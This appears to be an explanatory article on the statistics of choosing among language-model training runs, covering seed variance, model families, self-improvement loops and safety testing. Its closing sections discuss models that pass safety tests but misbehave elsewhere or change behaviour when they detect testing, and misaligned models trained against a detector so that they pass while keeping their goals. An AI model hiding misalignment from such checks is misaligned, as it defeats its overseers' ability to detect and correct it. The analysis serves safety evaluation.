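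The judge labeled 52.8 percent of the answers as non-refusals, but an audit estimated the true figure at about 27.8 percent. Such errors could exaggerate the agreement between siblings if the judge repeats them on similar answers. To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was still higher for siblings by 0.156 (95 percent interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels for the same answers.

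The last two rows show a larger limit on the result. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, models from the same pretraining run but fine-tuned on different safety examples agreed far less than unrelated models fine-tuned on the same safety examples. The pretraining run matters more than the pretraining data only if the later training stays the same.

These figures also give a rough idea of ρ for families. Two models from different runs of the same recipe correlate at 0.811, which leaves 0.189 to explain. Sharing a run accounts for 0.173 of that, or about 92 percent. If the safety data differ, the corresponding figure is (0.558 − 0.470) / (1 − 0.470), or about 17 percent. Four models from one base would count as about 1.1 independent models in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Real families could fall inside or outside this range, since their members often differ in several stages of later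 training.

### More base models or more fine-tuning seeds

The factors that affect how often a model fails differ from those that affect which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the variance in the overall non-refusal rate to the recipe, 32 percent to the base model within a recipe and 19 percent to the seed of the safety training.

Those shares are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the recipe's share is 12 to 70 percent, and with a second judge model, the three shares were 23, 49 and 28 percent. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, the base model accounted for 72 percent and the recipe for 12 percent.

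A developer who tests one model per recipe can easily rank the recipes wrongly. In 23.4 percent of such comparisons, the ranking was the opposite of the one based on all six models of each recipe. This still happened in 14.8 percent of comparisons where the recipes' averages were at least 2 percentage points apart.

The same trade-off as between branches and full reruns applies here. If a developer fine-tunes each of B base models with P seeds, the standard error of the recipe's average is

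SE = √(σ_B²/B + σ_P²/(B · P))

where σ_B is the standard deviation between base models and σ_P is the standard deviation between fine-tuning seeds. Chang and colleagues estimated these at 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points. More fine-tuning seeds reduce only the second term, but more base models reduce both.

| Base models | Fine-tuning seeds for each | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
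| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |

Two base models fine-tuned once each thus give a better estimate than one base model fine-tuned four times. According to the formula, this holds whenever σ_P² is less than twice σ_B². Chang and colleagues can't say for certain which variance is larger, and the intervals for 2.43 and 2.93 overlap, but two base models would still be better if the variances were equal.

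If the base models already exist, the better design also takes less GPU time, because it needs two fine-tuning runs instead of four. If the developer has to pretrain the base models, it takes about 80 percent more, because each pretraining run in the study took roughly 745 hours of GPU time, compared with 30 for the safety training.

This applies only to choosing a recipe for future pretraining. A developer who will build every product on one existing base model should instead fine-tune that model with several seeds.

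### Felsenstein's correction for shared ancestry

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), Joseph Felsenstein gave an example with 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits that were unrelated within each group could still appear strongly correlated across all 40 species, just because the two groups had different ancestors.

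He solved this by analyzing differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. Two sister species started from the same ancestor, so the difference between them reflects only what happened after they separated. The method calculates this difference for each trait, replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, and repeats the step down the family tree. A tree with n species gives n − 1 independent differences, which he called contrasts.

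Contrasts between distant relatives are usually larger, so the method divides each one by its expected size. It assumes that traits change like a random walk, with a variance that grows along each branch of the tree. If the branches to two relatives have lengths v₁ and v₂, then

scaled contrast = (x₁ − x₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are their values for one trait. The estimated ancestor is an average of the two that gives more weight to the relative with the shorter branch. Because this is only an estimate, the method adds v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂) to the branch below it.

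Suppose a developer has two fine-tuned models from base P and two from base Q.

| Model | Average answer length, in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 300 | 74 |
| P2 | 310 | 73 |
| Q1 | 200 | 66 |
| Q2 | 210 | 65 |

Across the four models, answer length and score have a correlation of 0.98 (p = 0.02). But within each family, the model with longer answers scores one point lower. Length appears to help only when the two families are compared, because one family's answers are 100 words longer and its scores are 8 points higher.

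If each fine-tuning branch has length 1 and each branch from the common origin to a base has length 4, the scaled contrasts are 7.1 words and −0.7 points within each family, and 33.3 words and 2.7 points between them. Their correlation, calculated around zero, is 0.80 with a p-value of 0.20. The developer has one comparison in favor of long answers and two against, which is far too little evidence to recommend them.

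For models, a branch length should reflect how much a stage of training makes a measurement vary. The variances in the jailbreak study could serve as branch lengths for refusal rates, about 4.4 for fine-tuning and 7.3 for a separate pretraining run of the same recipe. The tree itself can be harder to establish, because developers sometimes average the weights of two models or train one model on another's answers, which gives the resulting model more than one ancestor. Also, if developers deliberately changed a feature along with many others, the contrast still can't show which change mattered.

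### Restarting from several founders

Felsenstein's method works with an existing set of relatives, but an experimenter can instead create relatives in a way that separates the influences on them. Michael Travisano, Judith Mongold, Albert Bennett and Richard Lenski did this with *E. coli* in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995).

One evolution experiment used a founder from each of 12 populations that had evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. Each founder started three populations, and all 36 then evolved on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. A change in the overall average shows adaptation to the new environment. Differences among populations with the same founder show chance, and any additional differences between populations with different founders show the effect of their history.

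The populations ended up with similar fitness whatever their founder. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended more on history and chance.

A developer can apply the same design to a training method:

1. Choose at least three founders from separate pretraining runs. They should come from different families if the method is meant for general use, and from one recipe if only that recipe matters.
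2. Test every founder before training, both on the score that the training should raise and on other behaviors such as refusals.
3. Make at least two copies of each founder and give all of them the same training with different seeds, spending equal effort on tuning the settings for each founder.
4. If the aim is to compare a new method with an old one, train copies of every founder with each method.
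5. Compare the methods within each founder first, then check whether the gain differs between founders by more than chance would explain.

With r copies per founder, the three influences are

adaptation = average after training − average before

chance = average variance among copies of one founder

history = variance of the founders' averages after training − chance/r

The last formula subtracts chance/r because the founders' averages would differ through luck alone. In the invented example below, every copy was trained to solve mathematics problems, and the figures are percentages.

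| Founder | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 70, 72, 71 | 92 | 90, 88, 89 |
| B | 60 | 71, 73, 72 | 80 | 74, 78, 76 |
| C | 44 | 70, 73, 70 | 86 | 83, 81, 85 |

The average mathematics score rises by 19.3 points. Scores among copies of the same founder have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the founders' averages differ by no more than this chance variation would produce. For refusals, the standard deviation is 1.7 points from chance and 6.4 points from the founders' history. A developer who cares only about mathematics could therefore start from any founder, but one who also cares about refusals has reason to choose carefully.

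Adding founders usually makes the estimate of a method's average gain more precise than adding copies does. Suppose the true gain from a new method varies between founders with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck varies each run's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. Twelve runs on two founders, with three copies per method, give the average gain a standard error of 1.5 points. Twelve runs on six founders, with one copy per method, reduce it to 1.0, but then we can't tell how much of the variation between founders is luck. Three founders with two copies per method are a reasonable compromise, with a standard error of 1.3.

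### A gain that appeared in one family

Experiments with random rewards show why the founders should include more than one family. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, the figures given earlier. It also gained 24.1 points when the training rewarded only wrong answers, and 13.8 when it rewarded any answer in the required format.

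The team tested ten models: four from Qwen, four from Llama and two from OLMo2. Models from the same family mostly behaved alike. Rewards unrelated to correctness helped several Qwen models, but almost never helped the Llama and OLMo2 models and sometimes made them worse. If results within a family had a correlation of 0.8, the ten models would count as only about three independent ones. Confirming the gain on all four Qwen models would have given a researcher good evidence about Qwen but almost none about the other families.

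Two published training methods that used very little information about the correct answers worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on other families.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to code reasoning, their term for when a model writes a Python program as part of its answer without being able to run it. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 percent of its answers. It got 61 percent of those answers right, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Training with bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90 percent or more.

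To test whether the habit caused the improvement, they made untrained models begin every answer by proposing to use Python. Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell by 21.6 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. It also fell by 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, so the same change can have opposite effects on models within one family.

Random rewards don't favor code, so something else must have made it more common. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how much GRPO can change a probability in one round of updates. If the limit is a 20 percent rise, a token with a probability of 0.60 can rise to 0.72, but one at 0.010 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and runs with different seeds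 improved or got worse by chance.

Other researchers suspect that the Qwen models were trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, the test used in these experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8 percent. On a newer test, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

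Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains there, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from formatting. The untrained model scored far worse with a standard chat layout than without it, and training mostly recovered the difference. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model's internal layers and found that bad rewards can activate shortcuts to memorized answers, which supports the memory explanation.

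Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, although it makes the model's answers less varied. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and answers memorized by Qwen can't explain those gains. But their experiments mostly use MATH-500 too. They also cite a team led by Oertell that found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

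Differences in the training prompts may explain part of the disagreement. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when all the prompts were about mathematics. When the prompts came from general conversations, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the competing studies also used different clipping settings and models.

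Even while the dispute is unsettled, a developer can try a training method on at least two unrelated families before adopting it, add a random-reward run for each, and test the resulting models on problems written after all the models were trained. Shao and colleagues included such a test, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

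### Giving every model the same preparation

Families also differ in how much their pretraining prepared them for a particular test. A weaker model can lead because its developer happened to include more material similar to the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it.

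They compared 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings of the models agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without the extra training, tau averaged 0.52, meaning two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76 percent of model pairs on average. With it, tau averaged 0.76, or about 88 percent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

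A single factor explained 70 percent of the variance in scores before the extra training and 86 percent after it. Among the Qwen models, the figure rose from 74 to 93 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between ordinary rankings comes from unequal preparation rather than differences in what the models can learn.

For base models, a test that takes less compute gave a similar ranking. It measured how well each model predicted recent text before any fine-tuning, and its ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51.

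These results are most useful to a developer who is choosing a base model to train further. A developer who will deploy a model without further training should test it that way, because users will benefit from whatever preparation it already has. Fine-tuning on the training questions also can't correct for a model's memorization of the test answers.

Like the figures from the small trial runs, these cover easy pairs as well as hard ones. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the dominant factor rose with pretraining compute, so agreement is probably lower for two similar base models.

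## How earlier selections bias later ones

Developers usually keep the best model or recipe so far and test each new candidate against it, often on the same questions. If the incumbent won partly by luck, every later candidate has to beat its inflated score.

### The keep-if-better loop

In this loop, a researcher changes the current model, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats from whichever version was kept. Some research agents run the loop automatically. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent changes a model's design, trains the new version and compares it with the current "champion" on one number. If the number improves, the change becomes part of the new baseline. Otherwise the agent undoes it.

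Suppose four equally good models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The developer keeps the highest scorer, whose score is too high by about 0.7 points on average. The developer then considers a fifth model that is truly half a point better. The fifth model scores higher 69 percent of the time if the developer tests both models on new questions, but only 40 percent of the time if the developer compares their scores on the old ones.

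The incumbent's inflated score also makes worse models less likely to replace it. A fifth model that is half a point worse than the incumbent would win 31 percent of the time on new questions and 8 percent on the old ones.

When all candidates are equally good, the incumbent on a reused test is the one with the highest score so far. After k candidates, the next one beats that score with probability 1/(k + 1), so a sequence of 20 candidates produces 2.6 replacements on average. If every comparison used new questions for both models, each result would be a coin toss, and the average would be 9.5. Replacements on a reused test therefore become rarer over time even if the selection process has found nothing better than its first candidate.

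A developer can still accept harmful changes when candidates barely differ. Suppose each round brings 1,000 new questions and four candidates, all half a point worse than the incumbent. At least one candidate outscores the incumbent in 60 percent of rounds. If the developer always keeps the top scorer, whether candidate or incumbent, true performance falls by an average of 0.3 points per round, even though every accepted candidate outscored the incumbent.

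Late in a search, candidates often barely differ. *Rehearse* (2026) examined the logs of AutoSOTA, an automated research system. The share of proposed changes that improved the score fell from 70 percent in the first two rounds to 43 percent from the sixth round on, and the average improvement among those changes fell from 3.6 to 0.3 percent.

Repeated runs show when a search's improvements have become as small as the noise. An agent in *Large Discovery Models* (2026) reran earlier versions of its training code and estimated the noise at 0.0003 to 0.0005 bits per byte. It changed its search strategy once its improvements became that small. *Prime Agent* (2026) uses a stricter standard in a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model in as few steps as possible. Each record in the contest is an average over eight seeds.

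### Rewriting instructions on a small test

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies loops that edit written instructions and do not train weights, so its results show errors from testing and selection but not luck in training.

In the main experiments, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrites the instruction it works from. In each of 20 rounds, it sees four examples of its mistakes and writes four new versions. Greedy acceptance keeps the best-scoring version if it beats the current one by any amount. Every round reuses the same test items, called the selection set. Hu and Tang measure real performance on 600 held-out items. The tasks are TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

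In exploratory runs, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. Hu and Tang then wrote down a design and five hypotheses for a confirmatory study. The study covered four combinations of model and task, each with nine combinations of acceptance rule and selection-set size and eight seeds. The held-out items were new, and the examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They finished the plan 13 minutes before the first run and wrote the analysis script ten minutes after it began, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete.

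The table gives results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The excess is the final score on the selection set minus the held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
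| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 reused items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every case except Banking77 (p = 0.058). The error in the reported gain may differ from these figures, because the starting instruction's score on the same items can also be wrong.

The larger selection set led to larger real gains on TREC but not clearly on GSM8K. On Banking77, greedy loops made no real gains with a selection set of any size, even though their scores on the 16-item selection set rose by 12.5 points.

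Hu and Tang use the term "lock-in" to describe how an incumbent's inflated score could block later changes. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first round overstated their real gains by 9.1 points on average. Changes accepted later, against an incumbent chosen on the same items, overstated theirs by 5.2 points, about half of what their model predicts for fresh items. This is consistent with an inflated incumbent score, which a change must be better or luckier to beat.

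Whether lock-in blocked real improvements is less clear. In rounds 11 to 20 of exploratory runs with 256 items, 16 percent of candidates beat the incumbent on the held-out items, but only 1.7 percent beat it on the selection set. Most apparent improvements on the held-out items were smaller than 1.8 points, which is within that test's error.

In one small exploratory experiment, drawing new selection items every round made the outcome worse. Over three seeds, the loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and the average real gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. When items were reused, the incumbent's inflated score may have led the loops to reject mostly harmful changes. But the runs with new items also had fewer usable candidates per round, which could explain part of the difference.

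### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Greedy acceptance is the best rule for a single decision only if the average proposal is neutral. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change, s the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard error of a measured gain. If the measurement errors are independent and everything is roughly normal, the developer should accept the best candidate only if

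measured gain > −μ · e²/s²

In the earlier example, where past challengers averaged 1 point worse than the incumbent, the threshold is 1 point. With four times as many test questions, the threshold falls to 0.25 points. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on 16 fresh items, a rule of this kind beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted fewer changes.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and considers only questions that exactly one of the two versions gets right. On each question, the tester bets half the stake on the new version, so the stake grows by half if that version is right and shrinks by half if it is wrong. The tester accepts the change once the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, so the tester can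 safely check after every question and stop early.

ZayxShawn tried the test on small Qwen2.5 models that also edited only their instructions, with 40 reused questions. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful line, so removing that line was a large improvement. Greedy acceptance accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them brought no gain on separate questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful line.

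In another experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them produced no real gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance. PACE made fewer than one change per run.

PACE limits the risk of false acceptance for each candidate but not for a whole run, so 100 useless candidates could still lead to as many as five false acceptances on average. The limit also does not hold if the developer first uses the same questions to pick the best of several candidates.

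In the confirmatory study by Hu and Tang, stricter rules did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, a threshold calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance on average (95 percent interval −4.3 to +0.1). Another rule picked the best version on half the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. That rule ended 1.6 points behind, with a standard error of 1.2.

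An ordinary significance test did much worse on TREC, where the smaller model scored 7.4 points lower and the larger one 12.3 points lower. Across eight runs with the larger model, the test accepted only one change. PACE would have similar trouble with so few items, because a new version needs at least eight more wins than losses to be accepted.

The two studies disagree partly because the available improvements differed. ZayxShawn planted one that was easy to detect, while the TREC loops gained from several changes that a strict test on 16 items could miss. When ZayxShawn made the planted improvement smaller, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE 14. Reusing the items also raises the score a new candidate must beat under greedy acceptance, even without a formal test. A calibrated threshold might work better over a whole run if every decision used fresh items, but Hu and Tang did not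 test this.

### Measuring progress after a search

A separate audit set gives a more accurate estimate of progress, even if the loop keeps its greedy rule. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 items uses to score its candidates. The audit removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average real gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so one audit of this size often cannot show whether a loop has improved anything. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points requires a few hundred items.

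GEPA, a published program for improving instructions, also overstated its gains when it used a small validation set. With 16 validation items on TREC, its own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. When it started from an instruction that was already good, its scores showed a gain of 25.0 points, but the real gain was 1.6. With 256 items, the overstatement nearly disappeared, but the real gain was no larger. The smaller set had let GEPA try about ten times as many candidates for the same number of evaluations. A small, noisy test can therefore be a sensible way to search if the developer measures the result with different questions.

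*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that corrects the reported score rather than the choice of candidate. SIREN starts with the shortlist from a finished search and a new pool of questions. It repeatedly splits the pool, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. In tests with 11 models, the highest score on the shortlist averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value.

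That gap is not all bias. In these experiments, SIREN gives a candidate that is 5 points more accurate only about 5 percent more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a good winner should score above it. A developer who will deploy the winner should score it on fresh questions instead.

Each time a developer acts on a result from a held-out set, the next choice becomes less independent of that set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to slow this down, called a reusable holdout. A program compares each candidate's result on the search data with its result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, the developer sees only the search-data result. Otherwise, the developer sees the holdout result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

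*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of misleading results this method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. For a developer choosing among a few finished models, the added noise is a bigger drawback, because it would hide leads of a point or so. A simpler option for that developer is to leave a second holdout set untouched until the final choice.

### How equal lineages get unequal shares

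Earlier results also affect which models a developer trains next, because a lineage that has done well tends to get more compute. A simple model of this is an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, representing two equally good lineages. At each step, the developer draws a ball at random, gives the next unit of compute to that color's lineage, and returns the ball with another of the same color.

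After the first draw, the lineage that won it has two balls out of three, so its chance of winning the next is two thirds. After ten draws, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely. In the long run, each lineage's share can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Half the time, one lineage ends up with more than three quarters of the compute. With three equal lineages, the largest share averages 61 percent and the smallest 11 percent.

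A lineage that gets more compute gets more runs, so its best score tends to be higher even if the lineage is no better. If one lineage has had nine runs and an equally good one has had one, the first will have the best score 90 percent of the time. A developer who compares only the best scores will take this as evidence that it was right to give the first lineage more compute.

In the urn model, the smaller lineage always has some chance of getting the next run, but the economist W. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies can end with every new user choosing the same one. Users in his model have different preferences, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which Arthur called increasing returns.

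Suppose that half of a developer's training projects would score half a point higher in lineage A, and the other half would score half a point higher in lineage B. Each finished project improves later results in its lineage by 0.1 points, because the team has better tools and settings. Projects arrive in random order, and each goes to the lineage that would give the better result. Once either lineage is six projects ahead, it gives the better result even for projects that were initially better suited to the other, so all later projects go to it. This happens after 36 projects on average, and is equally likely to happen with either lineage.

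### Unequal tuning

Much of a lineage's improvement with use comes from finding better settings. Suppose two methods are equally good, and trying random settings for either gives results with a true standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 40 trials is about 2.2 points above average, and the best of five is about 1.2. The method with 40 trials therefore gives a model that is 1 point better, but it would lose that lead if the other method received 35 more trials.

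*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in language-model training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer, but many papers have claimed that newer ones train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and the newer optimizers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that changing only the step size in a recipe several of those papers had used made AdamW up to twice as fast.

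No newer optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The paper that introduced Soap, one of the newer optimizers, was among the few that had tuned AdamW independently, and its claim of a 1.4-fold speed-up was the closest to the new measurements.

In those papers, poor tuning put the incumbent at a disadvantage. Inside a developer's own program, it is more likely to hurt the challenger, because the default settings come from years of work with the incumbent. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that penalizes large weights, was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a newer optimizer. A quick trial of Lion with AdamW's setting would make Lion seem worse than it is.

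As with the training method POET, some optimizers led early in training and fell behind later. Muon was best with a moderate amount of data for the model's size, but the optimizers Soap and Kron overtook it with more data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

They tuned one setting at a time and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. That margin filters out some chance results, but it is less than half the standard deviation between seeds that Kim and colleagues measured in models of similar size. Some of the settings may therefore have been kept because of chance differences in loss.

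### When keeping the incumbent makes sense

A developer who stays with an incumbent may avoid a lot of work and give up little. At 1.2 billion parameters and the largest amount of data that Wen and colleagues tried at that size, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent on the benchmarks and Muon 66.98. A team that stayed with AdamW would have trained about 10 percent more slowly, but its model would have been no worse by this measure, and it would not have had to tune a new optimizer.

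Increasing returns also produce real improvements. In the example with lineages A and B, ten projects in one lineage improve it by one point, while five in each improve both by half a point. A team that works with one lineage for years also learns how it fails and which warning signs to watch for, and some of that knowledge doesn't transfer to another lineage. If the two are equally promising, concentrating on either is better than dividing the work, even if luck decided which one got ahead.

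The early leader is a poor choice if the other lineage would improve faster and the developer has enough projects left to benefit. Suppose A is 0.6 points ahead and improves by 0.10 points per project, while B would improve by 0.15. After 12 projects, B would be as good as A would have been with the same 12. If fewer than 12 projects remain, A is the better choice, but if 40 remain, B would finish 1.4 points higher. The developer can learn B's rate of improvement only by running some projects on it, which is a reason to keep running a few on the lineage that is behind.

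## Choosing among runs by a safety test

A developer choosing between runs may care less about a small difference in accuracy than about whether a model will do something harmful. Accuracy is easy to compare because every question adds some information, but harmful behavior can be so rare that most trials don't reveal it. It can also be hidden, so that a model passes the test but misbehaves elsewhere.

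### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a run has no failures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 percent. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A failure rate of 0.1 percent, well below the 1 percent limit, would still mean 1,000 failures a day in a model with a million daily conversations.

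A 300-trial safety test is of little use for ranking two fairly safe runs. If one run fails in 0.1 percent of trials and another in 0.01 percent, there is a 72 percent chance that neither will fail during the test. The developer will then choose by something else, such as accuracy, and may well keep the run that fails ten times as often. It takes about 3,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure from the worse run.

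The winner's curse also applies to safety tests. If four runs each fail in 1 percent of trials, the chance that at least one of them has no failures in 300 trials is 18 percent. If a developer picks one run out of four because it had no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 4.4/n instead of 3/n, or 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent for n = 300 trials.

If all four runs are clean, their average failure rate is probably below 0.25 percent, because the developer has 1,200 clean trials. But those trials are much weaker evidence about a fifth run of the same recipe, because some runs of a recipe may turn out dangerous while others don't. Four safe runs in a row are compatible with a recipe that produces a dangerous run up to 53 percent of the time.

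These figures apply only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than one trial. More trials of the same kind won't reveal a fault that appears only in situations the test leaves out, or one that disappears when the model detects that it is being tested.

### Fine-tuning seeds and harmful answers

Some safety failures are common enough that runs can be compared on them in the ordinary way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests and had another model judge which ones it fulfilled.

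After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. Training luck may not account for the whole gap, because the models' answers in these tests seem to have been partly random. If each answer were independently random with those probabilities, the highest and lowest of five equally harmful runs would differ by 4.6 points on average. Chance has probably also exaggerated the gap because it is the largest among 20 combinations of model, data and number of passes. But the runs still differed when the team removed the randomness from the answers.

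A developer who kept the 73 percent run would gain only a little safety, because fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed. Changing the training data helped far more. The fine-tuned models were much less harmful when Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own answers to the same questions.

The share of fulfilled requests also doesn't measure how bad the answers are, so two runs with the same score can do very different amounts of harm. For example, when asked for insults to use at a family dinner, a Llama model gave a harmless remark about the economy and a Mistral model gave a list of crude abuse. The judge counted both answers as fulfilling the request.

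### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

Misaligned goals are harder to test for than harmful answers. A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developer intended, and a detector is a test for misalignment. Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, 10 percent of which produce an aligned model. The detector is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the model is aligned. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea.

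Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass the safety test. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. Since 180 of the 1,000 pass, a developer needs 5.6 attempts on average to get one that passes.

The developer could instead use the detector during training and penalize the model whenever the model fails the test. Some AI safety researchers argue that this would make the detector useless. If a misaligned model needs only a small change in its weights to pass, training will probably make that change and leave the model's goals as they were. Nearly every model would then pass, and only 10 percent would be aligned, the same share as with no test.

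They compare this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. The test works fairly well on strangers in the street, but not on people who respond to a poster announcing the sentence and a large prize, because anyone can look up the translation before they arrive.

The 50 percent figure holds only if the developer picks each new idea without regard to earlier results. In practice, developers use past scores to decide what to try next, and they often want the highest score rather than just a passing score. The more they do this, the more their search resembles training against the detector, although it usually exploits a test's weaknesses far less than training does.

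A developer may also run out of attempts before any model passes the test. If it can train only four models, there is a 45 percent chance that all four fail. A model that fails has a 1.2 percent chance of being aligned. If the developer keeps a model that passes, and keeps a failing one only if all four fail, it has a 28 percent chance of ending up with an aligned model.

### Worse odds, and the case for training on the test

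An obvious objection is that both the training ideas and the detector will be worse than this. The general rule, for any pair of numbers, is

odds after passing = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

If only 1 percent of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, then passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2 percent. Researchers who favor selection agree that it is worth little if aligned models are very rare or good detectors are very hard to build. They claim that it gives a developer who detects misalignment a third option besides halting development and training against the detector.

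Several weak detectors can together match a strong one if their errors are independent. Three detectors that each double the odds would together multiply them by eight, which raises a probability of 1 percent to 7.5 percent. But if all three tend to miss the same cases, the second and third add much less.

Other researchers reply that training on the test can still be the better choice, because it may also raise the share of trained models that are aligned. Suppose it makes the detector useless but raises that share from 10 to 60 percent. The developer then does better than with selection, which gives 50 percent. If the share rises only to 30 percent, selection is better for a developer with unlimited attempts. A developer with four attempts would do slightly better to train on the test, and one who must deploy the first model they train gains from any increase.

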